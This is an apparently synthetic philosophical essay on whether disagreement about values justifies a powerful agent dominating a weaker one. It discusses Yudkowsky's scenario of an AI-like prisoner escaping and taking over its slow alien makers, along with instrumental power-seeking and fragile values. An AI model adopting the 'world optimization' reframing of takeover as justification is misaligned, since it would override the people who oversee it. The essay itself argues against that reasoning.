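# Optimising the World or Respecting Other Agents' Values: Whether Disagreement Justifies Domination

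## The argument from wanting a different world

People, communities and states disagree about how the world should be, and sometimes one of them has the power to impose its view by remaking the lives of the others. Moral and political philosophers have long debated when using such power is justified. Most of the usual answers depend on something the weaker party has done or is about to do, such as attacking someone, breaking an agreement or mistreating people in its care. A narrower question is whether disagreement alone could justify a strong agent in taking over a weak one's affairs, simply because it would prefer them arranged differently.

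In this debate, an *agent* is anything that has aims and acts on them, such as a person, a government, an imagined alien or perhaps a machine. Its *values* are what it ultimately cares about, as distinct from what it wants as a means, such as money or a faster computer. *Interference* means actually obstructing or altering another agent's choices. An *optimiser* is an agent that acts to bring about the world it ranks highest, whatever stands in the way.

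### The prisoner and the slow aliens

The question took its present form in 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*. The guest, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about superintelligent AI and the danger he expects from it, asked Fridman to imagine being trapped inside a computer run by aliens. The aliens move extremely slowly compared with Fridman, and they want a society very different from the one he would want. In particular, they practise something like factory farming. Fridman could escape and take over.

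In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) reports that Yudkowsky, grinning, told Fridman to think of the takeover as "world optimization" instead of "world domination". Yudkowsky reminded him that the point was that "they want the world to be one way" and "you want the world to be a different way".

"Domination" here means takeover, though political philosophers also use the word for unchecked power over someone, even if that power is never used. Relabelling the takeover as "optimisation" matters more than the joke suggests. Domination is a relation between two parties, one of whom loses, while optimisation is a relation between an agent and a state of the world. Under the new label, the aliens are no longer a party but part of what the prisoner is improving.

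In the illustration Fridman stands in for an AI and the aliens for humanity, so it would be unfair to read it as a defence of conquest. A listener who catches himself planning the escape has learned something about how a capable agent with other aims might, even without malice, see its makers as slow, in charge, and getting things wrong. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that Fridman is presumably "nice" and would not slaughter the aliens on the way out, and Fridman eventually agreed. Yudkowsky worries that such niceness is, as Carlsmith quotes him, "very contingent and specific to humans", or at least to evolved creatures, and that AIs won't have it by default. In 2004 he was already advising an imagined team of programmers, who could let their own values rule the future, to give the rest of humanity a say, partly for reasons of fairness and "not being a jerk".

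So the line about wanting the world to be different is best read as describing a motive. In the introduction to the essay's series, Carlsmith likewise says that he is less concerned with Yudkowsky's own views than with an abstracted story that Yudkowsky's writings often express. Still, it is easy to treat a motive as a justification, especially for a listener who has just been invited to imagine having the motive and has found it rather appealing.

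### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith answers that for a liberal, the difference in wants is "not good enough". He means liberalism in the political-philosophy sense, which has little to do with the American party label. Such liberals hold that people with different values can live together under rules that leave each free to run their own life, and that anyone who wants to coerce someone must justify it. Much of this relies on *spheres*, the parts of the world that are properly under one agent's control, such as its body, home or property.

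Carlsmith argues that conflicts of preference are constant. In his view, other people could always be making better use of what they own, but that doesn't entitle him to take over their backyards as soon as he is strong enough to get away with it. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, he gave the everyday example of a neighbour who sits in his backyard absorbed in a very low-value hobby, when another hobby would give him far more pleasure. Most of us still think the backyard is his, and that nobody may walk in and rearrange it.

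The essay also gives a positive account of what Yudkowsky called being nice. Carlsmith thinks a nice agent responds directly to the preferences of those it deals with. The aliens' desire not to be killed is in itself a *pro tanto* reason not to kill them, which means that other reasons can outweigh it. He thinks niceness also involves helping others on their own terms when this requires little sacrifice, and not enslaving or oppressing them, but it does not require adopting their preferences.

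These are two different ideas, and the reply needs both. If the aliens' wishes were only one consideration among others, a large enough benefit would outweigh them, and gaining a whole planet is a large benefit. But the neighbour's claim to his backyard seems to stop other people's plans for it from counting as reasons to enter it.

Carlsmith grants that the liberal ethic leaves unclear when something becomes "someone's", whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and how taxation fits in. He also doesn't expect agents in general to converge on it. He claims only that humans have *some* ethic of this kind. That refutes the idea that humans are really optimisers who happen to favour nicer things than paperclips, but it isn't enough to persuade someone who has thought about the liberal ethic and concluded that it is a mistake.

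### Difference and harm

The prisoner's takeover must look tempting largely because of the factory farming. The story combines two grounds for acting, that the aliens' values differ from Fridman's and that they are hurting victims. Yudkowsky mentions only the difference in his closing line, but a listener who is tempted by the takeover may be responding to the harm. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky also appeals to harm in the story *Three Worlds Collide*, where humans decide to intervene by force against aliens who eat their own conscious, suffering children.

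To separate the grounds, Carlsmith imagines Fridman waking up on a different planet, in a civilisation of peaceful paperclippers. (The paperclipper, nicknamed Clippy, is a stock figure in writing about AI. Its only ultimate aim is to make paperclips, and it represents values that seem worthless to us.) There is no suffering and very little happiness. The inhabitants use all their resources to make paperclips. Fridman likes fun a good deal more than paperclips, and he could convert the factories. Carlsmith finds it "very plausible" that the right thing is mostly to leave the inhabitants alone, perhaps escaping to another planet but not taking over the government.

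The difference in values is at least as wide here as in the original case, since the slow aliens presumably care about something other than office supplies. But without victims, most of the case for taking over seems to disappear. Conversely, if aliens agreed with Fridman that factory farming is terrible but continued it out of habit, the case for intervening would be about as strong as before, even though there would be no difference in values on this point. Harm to victims is a separate ground for intervention, with its own difficulties (the aliens may not agree that what they do is harm), and one can accept it while denying that a difference in values is enough.

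In the original story, Fridman is also a prisoner. If he has a right to get out of the box, that right doesn't obviously include taking control afterwards. Carlsmith suggests that Fridman might go to another planet, which would let him escape without ruling anyone here.

A reader called Slimepriestess objected to the peaceful planet example in a comment under Carlsmith's essay, arguing that paperclips make alien values look empty. Real alien values would probably have something in them that an outsider could admire, just as people who dislike death metal can respect its artistry. That seems right, but it strengthens Carlsmith's argument, because if restraint is correct towards a civilisation whose projects look worthless, it should be easier to defend towards one whose projects are merely strange.

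A more serious worry is that readers may reach their verdict for the wrong reasons. Takeovers are usually bloody and conquerors are usually overconfident, and readers may be reacting to those facts without noticing. Carlsmith doesn't specify how much harm this takeover would do, so a defender of optimisation can reasonably ask for a version in which nobody dies and Fridman is certain of success, and can say that leaving the factories alone would then be a waste. Someone who holds back on principle has to say that the paperclippers would still have a complaint. Many people will say so, but they then need an argument as well as a verdict about the case.

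### The argument in four steps

Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith sets out the reasoning from wanting to taking over as a formal argument. It can be put like this:

1. I prefer world W to the world they are making.
2. I can bring W about at an acceptable cost.
3. An agent may, or should, bring about what it ranks highest.
4. So I may remake their world.

The steps need a small repair because premise 1 only compares two worlds, while premise 3 is about the top of a ranking. Let W be the world I rank highest among those within my reach. The "acceptable cost" in premise 2 is also only acceptable *to me*, since what the aliens lose counts only to the extent that I happen to care about it.

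Most of the trouble is in premise 3, which has at least three meanings.

The argument can be read as a claim about rationality: an agent that could get what it most wants and doesn't try is making a mistake about means and ends. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carlsmith explains the underlying thought to newcomers. Power is useful for a great many values, so an agent that cares how the world goes in the long run will often get more of what it wants if it controls everything. Yudkowsky's illustration depends only on this claim about rationality, because anyone deciding whether to fear a machine has to know what it would have reason to do, not what it would be entitled to do. But a burglar also has an excellent means-end reason to choose the house with the open window, and although that is a good reason for the householder to fit a lock, it doesn't give the burglar a right to come in.

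Even as a claim about rationality, the premise leads to conquest only for some agents. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguished agents that have preferences only about the state of the universe in the distant future from agents that also have other preferences, such as following norms and respecting boundaries. Byrnes counts humans among the second kind, and for them a takeover can be a mistake by their own standards.

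In a footnote to *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith adds that such a mistake may be impossible to undo. Many human values are about who gets what sort of power, so pursuing power can itself violate them, even if that power would later bring perfect insight into what one should have done. Carlsmith compares this to a man who stops to ask a genie for the right decision while his mother is drowning. The genie may correctly answer that he should have saved her, but by then she has drowned.

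Premise 3 can also be a claim that the best world ought to exist and that agents ought to bring it about. Premise 1 then has to change from "I prefer W", which is a fact about me, to "W is better", which I could be wrong about and the aliens would dispute. Even if I'm right, that doesn't by itself entitle me to impose W, just as I can't enter my neighbour's backyard merely because he would be better off with a different hobby. Getting from a ranking of outcomes to a licence to act takes a further principle, such as the consequentialist one that an act is right if its results are at least as good as those of any alternative. Someone who accepts that principle does have an argument for step 4, but it depends on W being better, and my wanting W, however strongly, adds nothing to it.

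On the remaining reading, permission, premise 3 means that an agent does no wrong in bringing about what it ranks highest. Step 4 then follows immediately, but it is hard to see why anyone should accept the premise. Premises 1 and 2 state only a preference and an ability. Neither mentions anything the aliens have done, so any agent with different tastes and enough strength could make the same argument. The aliens could make it too, since they might prefer their computer to be doing something else and could easily change what it does.

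Perhaps both sides have the permission, just as two boxers are each allowed to hit the other. In that case neither side's permission gives the other any reason to yield, and the prisoner can no longer offer the argument to the aliens as a justification. Carlsmith argues that the more we allow differences in values to justify violence and coercion, the more we are asking for violence and coercion, or for everyone to have the same values, or (he thinks this likeliest) for violence and coercion aimed at giving everyone the same values.

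A defender can make the weaker claim that an agent may bring about what it ranks highest *provided it wrongs nobody in doing so*. This is much easier to believe, but it requires the prisoner to show that taking over the aliens' world would not wrong them, and how much he wants a different world is irrelevant to that.

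## Why a ranking of whole worlds respects no boundaries

An agent can follow the central rule of rational choice theory, to maximise expected utility, without interfering with what belongs to others. The rule therefore doesn't establish premise 3, that an agent may or should bring about what it ranks highest. It can seem to, because the word "maximise" suggests that anyone who follows the rule must be an optimiser.

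### What the axioms require

A *utility function* gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. The numbers record only these preferences, not an amount of pleasure or money the agent is trying to build up.

Decision theorists use gambles to find out how far apart the numbers should be. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. The same preferences can also be represented by giving Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5.

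The *expected utility* of a gamble is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles fit the rule "maximise expected utility" exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
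- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays true when both are mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

The usual defence of transitivity is that people with circular preferences can lose money for nothing. Someone who swaps A for B, then B for C, and then pays a little to swap C for A ends up where she started but poorer. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* also starts from circular preferences to explain why one would expect an advanced AI to reason in terms of expected utility.

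None of the axioms mentions what the preferences are about. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma points out that the theory prescribes no particular ends and only rules out certain combinations of preferences. A paperclipper can satisfy all four axioms, and so can a person whose strongest preference is never to enter a neighbour's garden uninvited.

An outcome can include how it came about, so a theory that deals only in outcomes can still account for this second person's apparent concern with acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if an act involves lying, the description of each of its possible outcomes can include that fact, and the agent can treat its own lies differently from other people's. Likewise, "my neighbour has roses because he planted them" and "my neighbour has roses because I broke in and planted them" are different outcomes, and an agent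 can coherently rank them far apart.

Thoma discusses the worry that if descriptions can include any difference, the axioms rule out almost nothing. Someone with circular preferences can always say that A when compared with B is a different thing from A when compared with C. One remedy, which she takes from the philosopher John Broome, is to add that it is irrational to care about some differences. It would be hard to argue that this applies to the difference between a gift and a burglary.

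So premise 3 doesn't follow from rationality alone. In the only sense the axioms support, an agent that prefers to leave others alone does what it ranks highest by leaving them alone. Commenting on *Being nicer than Clippy*, Steven Byrnes adds that preferences about norms can survive an agent's own reflection, and that such an agent can still be very capable. He concedes that, other things being equal, a rival that cares only about the distant future would get more of what it wants in that future. That may be a good reason to worry about the rival, but it doesn't show that the more scrupulous agent has made a mistake.

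### Ranking everything at once

Rationality leads an agent to takeover only if it has preferences of a particular kind. The usual candidate is an *axiology*, a ranking of whole worlds from better to worse. It might rank them by total happiness, average happiness, beauty or complexity. Carlsmith remarks that axiology is "no respecter of boundaries", because everyone's home is part of the world. A ranking of worlds by beauty therefore takes into account how beautiful other people's kitchens are. Who owns a kitchen makes no difference unless somebody deliberately includes ownership in the ranking. An axiology could even rank worlds only by how well people observe each other's boundaries, regardless of what happens inside them. Carlsmith allows for this but finds it rare in practice.

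An optimiser also needs consequentialism to justify acting on its ranking. According to *Consequentialism* (2020), an encyclopedia article, that view seems to put no constraints on the means to an end, so it never rules out an action on principle alone. Rights also fit badly into consequentialism. My neighbour's right to his garden gives *me* a reason to stay out of it, but a ranking that is the same for everyone reflects only that a trespass has happened somewhere.

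Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian inspecting people's hobbies with growing dismay. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an optimiser scores three households on its own scale. It thinks it could raise each to 9 by forcibly replacing the hobby with a better one, and that doing so would lose 1 point per household.

| Household | Chosen hobby | Score now | Score after forced change, minus cost | Net gain |
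|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim | trashy television | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Maria | stamp collecting | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Alicia | noise music | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | | 15 | 24 | 9 |

The optimiser rearranges all three. The fact that Maria chose her stamps appears nowhere in the table.

Suppose the optimiser dislikes forcing people, and subtracts a penalty for each forced change. With a penalty of 2.5, it spares only Alicia's noise music, and with 3.5 it spares Jim's television as well. With any penalty above 4, it leaves all three households alone, so on this street it behaves just as a liberal would, while remaining a coherent optimiser.

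But then the optimiser discovers a much better use for the houses, which scores 100 instead of 9. The net gains are now 94, 95 and 93, so a penalty of 5 or even 50 protects nobody, though the optimiser is as averse to force as before and the households have done nothing new. In a footnote to *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith says that the same problem affects moral theories with rules that give way only when the stakes are high enough. However high the threshold, a large enough amount of whatever the theory values will exceed it.

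An obvious fix is to make the penalty infinite so that no score can outweigh it, but this breaks the continuity axiom and gives odd results when there is any risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for an absolute ban on killing the innocent, since many ordinary acts carry a tiny chance of killing someone. Similarly, an optimiser with an infinite penalty for wrecking Maria's garden could never drive past her house, because it might lose control of the car. The encyclopedia suggests that theories with absolute prohibitions may need a better account of risk. Another option is to treat restraint as a limit on what one may do in pursuit of any score (a side-constraint), rather than as a very large penalty.

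### Total utilitarianism and replacement

Total utilitarianism, the best-known axiology in moral philosophy, can easily produce scores like the 100 used here. It ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's well-being, which in the classic version is pleasure minus pain, and tells agents to make that sum as large as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism illustrates the view with promises. Breaking a promise isn't wrong in itself, and only the effect on other people counts. Ownership presumably works the same way, so Maria's ownership of the garden matters only because of what happens if somebody ignores it.

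A sum of well-being also doesn't depend on whose well-being is added. Human bodies are probably a very inefficient way of turning matter and energy into pleasure, and Carlsmith notes that a utilitarian would in theory prefer "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. A utilitarian with enough power would then have the same reason as the paperclipper to kill everyone, since our atoms could be used to make more of what each of them values.

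Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, turns this into a thought experiment. Someone can kill every sentient being on Earth and replace them with new ones, perhaps brains in vats or sentient machines, so that total future well-being is slightly higher. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right. Knutsson is responding to the complaint that *negative* utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, seems to recommend destroying the world. He argues that those who make this complaint often hold theories open to objections at least as persuasive. This leaves open whether replacement refutes utilitarianism, but the ranking of worlds clearly overrides people's spheres here, including their bodies.

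Some utilitarians answer that sparing the existing population would take almost none of the available resources. In an online discussion of how most utilitarians feel about replacement thought experiments, one commenter agrees with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that refusing to leave existing beings even one galaxy out of billions would be absurdly monomaniacal and overconfident. This seems right as practical advice, but it protects people only while sparing them takes so little. Knutsson asks about an agent who already dominates everyone on Earth, such as a totalitarian ruler, and has the technology to kill and replace them. If Earth is all there is to use, sparing its inhabitants takes more than a negligible share of the resources.

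A more general answer relies on rules. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the philosopher Nick Beckstead explains that an *act* consequentialist does whatever does most good on each occasion, while a *rule* consequentialist works out which rules would have the best results if everyone followed them, and follows those. "Leave other people's hobbies alone" is probably a good rule, because people are often wrong about what would improve their neighbours' lives. Suppose a botched rearrangement scores 1 instead of 9, and the optimiser succeeds with probability *p*. After subtracting the 1 point lost by forcing a change, the average result is 9*p* + (1 − *p*) − 1, or 8*p*. An optimiser that succeeds less than half the time should leave all three households alone, and it should interfere with Alicia's noise music only if it succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time.

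This is a serious reason for restraint and may be enough for most human meddlers. But it depends on the meddler being unreliable, so it gives the prisoner who is certain of success no reason to hold back. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* also lists the objection that rule versions collapse into act versions. If "leave hobbies alone unless you are reliably right" has better results than the flat rule, a rule consequentialist should prefer it, and enough such exceptions lead back to doing whatever is best each time. Defenders can reply that people have to learn the rules and will abuse complicated exceptions in their own favour. Carlsmith observes that following a norm for this sort of reason, when breaking it looks better, means trusting something one hasn't fully calculated.

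Utilitarians can also say that choosing for oneself increases well-being. People tend to enjoy what they have chosen and resent what someone has forced on them, so an imposed hobby may score 6 where a chosen one would score 9. Subtracting the cost of 1 leaves 5, which is worse than Alicia's noise music and no better than Jim's television, but still better than Maria's stamps. Like the penalty, the loss from being forced has to be greater than 4 to protect Maria. This loss is also a prediction about how people will feel, which may be false of someone who settles happily into whatever she is given.

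John Stuart Mill proposed that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that people who know both kinds prefer the higher ones. This view counts against a future of crude, identical pleasure, but not against replacing us with beings whose pleasures are even finer than ours. It also strengthens the case for confiscating Jim's television, if Mozart is a higher pleasure than trashy television.

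### Counting what everyone wants

All these calculations use somebody else's idea of what is good for the household. *Preference utilitarianism* instead counts what people want, and tries to satisfy as much of it as possible. The two approaches often agree, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* gives examples where they differ: a monk chooses to fast for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling, and people decline to enter a machine that would give them bliss. Carlsmith sees why preference utilitarianism appeals to someone who doubts that any values are objectively correct and doesn't want to impose his own, since it lets him act on a compromise between everyone's wills.

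Finding the compromise requires comparing how strongly different people want things, which the utility functions of decision theory don't allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people may rank Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam identically, and have the same preferences over lotteries between them, even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Adding up their wants requires a further assumption about how to put them on one scale.

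Carlsmith thinks that even with such a scale, the view fails in cases involving sadists, paperclippers and merely possible people. Imagine an enormous number of sadists who all want Maria to suffer but will never find out whether she does. A hedonist can ignore them because they would get no pleasure from her suffering, but they still want it. If each preference has some weight, enough of them together outweigh hers. Similarly, if paperclippers make up most of the agents in the universe, a preference utilitarian on Earth should use steel for paperclips instead of hospitals, even if the paperclippers will never know. One can refuse to count such preferences, but then somebody has to decide which ones qualify, and the view was supposed to avoid imposing anyone's judgement.

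Possible people raise a stranger problem, because a powerful agent can create the wants that it then satisfies. It could fill Maria's house with tiny minds that each want one switch to be on, and then turn the switches on. If the new wants count as much as hers, replacing her could again count as an improvement. If wants count even when nobody ever has them, a paperclipper that doesn't exist might have a claim on us, and might prefer us to spend our metal on paperclips rather than on building it. Philosophers dispute whether anything can be better or worse for someone who never exists. Ingmar Persson argues that it can, but Bykvist and a co-author argue in *Persson's merely possible persons* that his case fails.

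The agent could also leave Maria where she is and alter her until she adores Mozart. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes "preference-affecting" views, which favour satisfying the wants people have but are neutral about creating new satisfied ones. On these views, altering Maria is worse for her because it abandons the wants she had, and creating the switch-loving minds adds no value. This solves the problem of manufactured wants but not the problem of the sadists, who already exist.

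Carlsmith claims that other people's preferences supply *pro tanto* reasons, so they matter but aren't the whole of ethics. This differs from concern for welfare, because Maria might be happier with Mozart and still not want it, and her not wanting it counts against forcing it on her. It also differs from the optimiser's penalty, which was the same for every household, because a reason based on someone's preferences can be stronger when they mind more. The claim doesn't commit Carlsmith to serving the sadists, whose wishes can be outweighed, or perhaps disregarded. But a score of 100 may also outweigh Maria's wishes.

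### Dearnaley's objection

In a comment under *Being nicer than Clippy*, Roger Dearnaley objects that Carlsmith contrasts utilitarianism with liberalism when utilitarianism already includes it "pro tanto". On his account, a civilisation's utility combines the opinions of all its members. Each person knows best what they find fun, and their opinion about their own backyard is particularly relevant. People also value being free to do as they like at home, so that freedom counts towards the total. Dearnaley concludes that an optimiser that pursues only its own favourite pattern is a caricature of what utilitarians propose.

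The objection at first handles the three households well. Much of what looks sinister in the original example came from using the optimiser's scores of 5, 4 and 6, whereas Dearnaley would ask the residents for theirs. Suppose Maria gives her stamps 9 and the imposed hobby 4. The forced change then loses 5 points for her and takes 1 point to carry out. If she values being left alone at 10, it loses another 10, making a total loss of 16 with no gain. A utilitarian who counts this way would not want to change Maria's hobby, even without a special aversion to force.

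A score of 100 is also harder to reach. If a change were worth that much to Maria herself, the optimiser could presumably offer it to her, so the points have to come from other people. Dearnaley's condition that her hobby mustn't massively reduce anyone else's utility shows that other people are included in the sum. Suppose passers-by would each gain half a point from seeing her stamp room turned into a rose garden. Thirty-two of them would gain 16 points in total, exactly balancing her loss, and a thirty-third would tip the total against her. Two hundred would gain 100 points, far more than she loses.

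Dearnaley could give Maria's opinion extra weight because it is her house, or refuse to count what strangers want done with it. Extra weight raises the number of strangers needed to outweigh her, but enough of them still could. Refusing to count their preferences would protect her against any number of strangers, but it requires deciding who gets a say over the stamp room before adding up anyone's preferences.

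## How many agents would count as having the wrong values

Suppose a difference in values were enough to justify taking control of someone's affairs. The number of people at risk would depend on how big the difference had to be. If only paperclippers and other very strange minds differed enough, most of us could accept the principle without worrying about losing control of our own affairs. But part of the reasoning that makes AI look dangerous implies that tiny differences in values matter enormously, and it is hard to stop that reasoning from applying to people too.

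### Fragile values

In the essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless detailed human values shape it. The future wouldn't have to be full of humans. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and whose lives he could never understand. But he thinks such a galaxy won't appear by luck, because something has to want it and most possible minds wouldn't.

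He thinks leaving out a single part of human values could ruin everything. A mind that had all our values except boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might care about our favourite feelings but not what they are about, and so feel forever that it was making discoveries and finding love while doing neither. *In Praise of Boredom* picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities it would be worst to lose. He adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only those three.

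A more general argument for fragility relies on *extremal Goodhart*, a version of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law says roughly that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. In the extremal version, two measures agree in ordinary cases but diverge when someone maximises one of them.

For example, suppose Ann scores a holiday by adding up how pleasant each day was. Ben does the same, except that he gives no points for an exact repeat of an earlier day. A day at the beach is worth 8, a hike 7, a concert 9 and a museum 6. A four-day holiday with one of each scores 30 for both, or 21 if they miss the concert because of flu. Since they have never had exactly the same day twice, they have always agreed about which holidays were better, and may not know that their values differ.

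Then Ann gains control of the next million days and fills them all with the same concert. Together, those days score 9 million on her scale but only 9 on Ben's, which is less than the four-day holiday scores on his.

If Ben had been in charge, he would have looked for a million different days. Suppose they averaged 5 points, because good ideas run out. He and Ann would both score the result at 5 million, which is more than half of her maximum. So fragility needn't be mutual, since Ann has much less to fear from Ben's rule than he has from hers.

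The example also shows that "slightly different" is ambiguous. The two scoring rules differ by one clause, but their scores differ by almost 9 million in the extreme case. If two scales never differed by more than 1 point about *any* possible world, maximising the wrong one would lose at most 2 points, 1 from overrating the world chosen and 1 from underrating the world passed over. Extremal Goodhart is therefore a worry about values that agree only in the cases people have met so far. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith says that the argument isn't airtight, and that somebody still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

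### From machines to the present self

Carlsmith applies extremal Goodhart to people, since it isn't specific to machines. Some of his friends think endlessly repeated bliss, or life in an experience machine, would be fine. Yudkowsky seems to think such values would destroy everything worthwhile. If the friends still held them *on reflection*, meaning after learning the facts and thinking hard, they would be paperclippers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

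Classical and negative utilitarians have similar bodies and thinking styles, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would empty it. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so one person's ideal universe may have little in it for another. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then diverge. Nearly all of these systems agree about giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. Taken to extremes, though, utilitarianism may recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality may have everyone singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

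Someone who takes this seriously will trust nobody else with the future. But his own values will change too. Carlsmith suggests that he might read a book, fall in love or get indigestion, and that his values might shift slightly for reasons that have nothing to do with better thinking. If a slight difference in values is enough to rule someone out, he can't trust his future self either, only the person he is right now.

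Carlsmith makes clear that Yudkowsky doesn't hold this view, though some of Yudkowsky's commitments lead toward it. It is still a serious problem for anyone who thinks that a difference in values justifies control. On their view, a student who expects to be more conservative at fifty would be entitled to take every important decision away from their fifty-year-old self in advance. People do sometimes bind their later selves, for instance by giving money away while they still want to, but few think that expecting to change their minds is always a good enough reason to do so.

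Distrusting an agent with great power also doesn't give us a reason to dominate it, just as not wanting my neighbour to rule the galaxies doesn't give me a reason to rule his house. Carlsmith observes that people have never had a common utility function. They live together partly by keeping anyone from becoming dictator, so they never find out what each of them would do with that power. He therefore suggests treating the problem as one of the balance of power as well as of values. He admits that this is limited comfort, since a world divided between paperclippers and staple-maximisers might be no better than a world of paperclips, and people who care about better things need enough power to protect them. But they can have that power without ruling everyone else.

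A commenter under the essay adds that if adding powerful agents with different values always made things worse for us, population growth would be bad for us too, because each new person reduces our share of power. The commenter doubts that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion.

### Where the regress can stop

The slide towards the present self depends on three assumptions, each open to doubt: that whoever controls the future will optimise it intensely, that value is fragile under such optimisation, and that people's values won't converge on reflection.

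Ann does so much damage because she controls a million days and never has enough concerts. She would do less if she had to agree the programme with Ben, or if a thousand concerts satisfied her. Carlsmith considers the possibility that people's selfish wants "saturate" in this second way, so that people use the rest of their resources for more impartial ends. But he asks why, if saturation would make humans less dangerous, someone couldn't give AIs values that saturate too.

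Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists what she sees as holes in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. She had earlier questioned fragility in particular, because the standard examples involve values that lack something huge, such as boredom or consciousness. Someone describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a machine that has learned from many pictures of faces rarely leaves them out. An AI that learned values from examples might likewise get them slightly wrong without losing everything.

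This reply works well against the examples, but less well against extremal Goodhart. The image that such a system scores highest for being a face may look wrong even if the typical faces it produces look fine. When researchers adjust an image to make part of a neural network respond as strongly as possible, they often get something full of noise. Grace's other doubt avoids this difficulty. She thinks the argument assumes that an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its first set of values for ever. If AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct its mistakes faster than its influence grows. Laws and social pressure already correct some of the mistakes of companies and individuals whose aims are far from perfect.

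As for convergence, Yudkowsky thinks that reality corrects beliefs but not values. Someone with a false belief makes predictions that fail, but nothing comparable happens to someone with an unusual utility function, so reflection can lead different minds to very different places. Carlsmith asks which part of this doesn't apply to humans. Shared genes, brains and upbringing might bring people together on reflection, but he regards this as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. (If values had an objective standard that people could discover, it would be easier to defend.)

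One can also accept all three assumptions and still avoid the regress by denying that a difference in values is enough to justify taking control. The assumptions would then be reasons to stop anyone, including oneself, from getting power over everything.

### Hanson on AIs and descendants

The economist Robin Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it, or treating it as an outsider because it is different. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Hanson says that talk of very different and very capable AIs triggers a general fear of difference, and that "hate" and "intolerance" aren't too strong for the result.

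As Carlsmith reconstructs the charge, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill and steal, and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson rejects both claims. He thinks people will design AIs to fit roughly human roles, and that laws and social incentives will restrain them as they restrain us. He also thinks future humans will be stranger than we imagine. Human values have changed a great deal, mostly through competition, accident and new technology rather than careful reasoning, and they will keep changing even without AI.

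Carlsmith replies that it is reasonable to fear some differences. If Bob likes murdering people, it isn't bigotry to keep him away from a baby. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs trained for human jobs will have human-like values, or that laws will still protect humans if AIs hold most of the hard power. This seems right, but it leaves open how to treat peaceful agents who merely want something odd.

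The point about descendants is harder to answer. If human values will drift until our descendants are like paperclippers to us, then anyone who wants a good future has a reason to control those descendants more tightly. Hanson doesn't want people to draw that conclusion, and argues that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. Creatures that wanted to maximise suffering would also be glad that we hadn't interfered with their values.

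Carlsmith's preferred test is whether the Greeks *themselves* would be glad on reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but on the traditional view he would come to agree with us if we explained why nobody is by nature another person's property. Preventing abolition would therefore have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't give this answer, because he denies that reasoning drove the change. He seems committed to saying that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and that we should copy their restraint anyway. Carlsmith says this sounds likely to leave us horrified by our own descendants.

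Slavery is also a poor example of a mere difference in values, because it has victims. A better test would be a harmless change, such as descendants who lose all interest in music and take up stacking boxes. Hanson could say that we shouldn't interfere with them, just as we don't interfere with a neighbour's hobby, but the neighbour already exists and the descendants don't. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, a paperclipper. Someone diverts it to a button that creates Bill, who has strict moral principles. This doesn't brainwash Sally, because she never existed. So one can try to influence what sort of people will exist without claiming a right to rule them once they do. Carlsmith warns that current AI training doesn't create a mind from scratch and raises much more serious worries about brainwashing than the boulder case does.

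### Giving everyone a say

Yudkowsky advised his imagined programmers to give the rest of humanity a say. To do this, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that their superintelligent AI should act on what humanity *would* want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A does what he said but doesn't really help him. His "extrapolated volition" is for box B.

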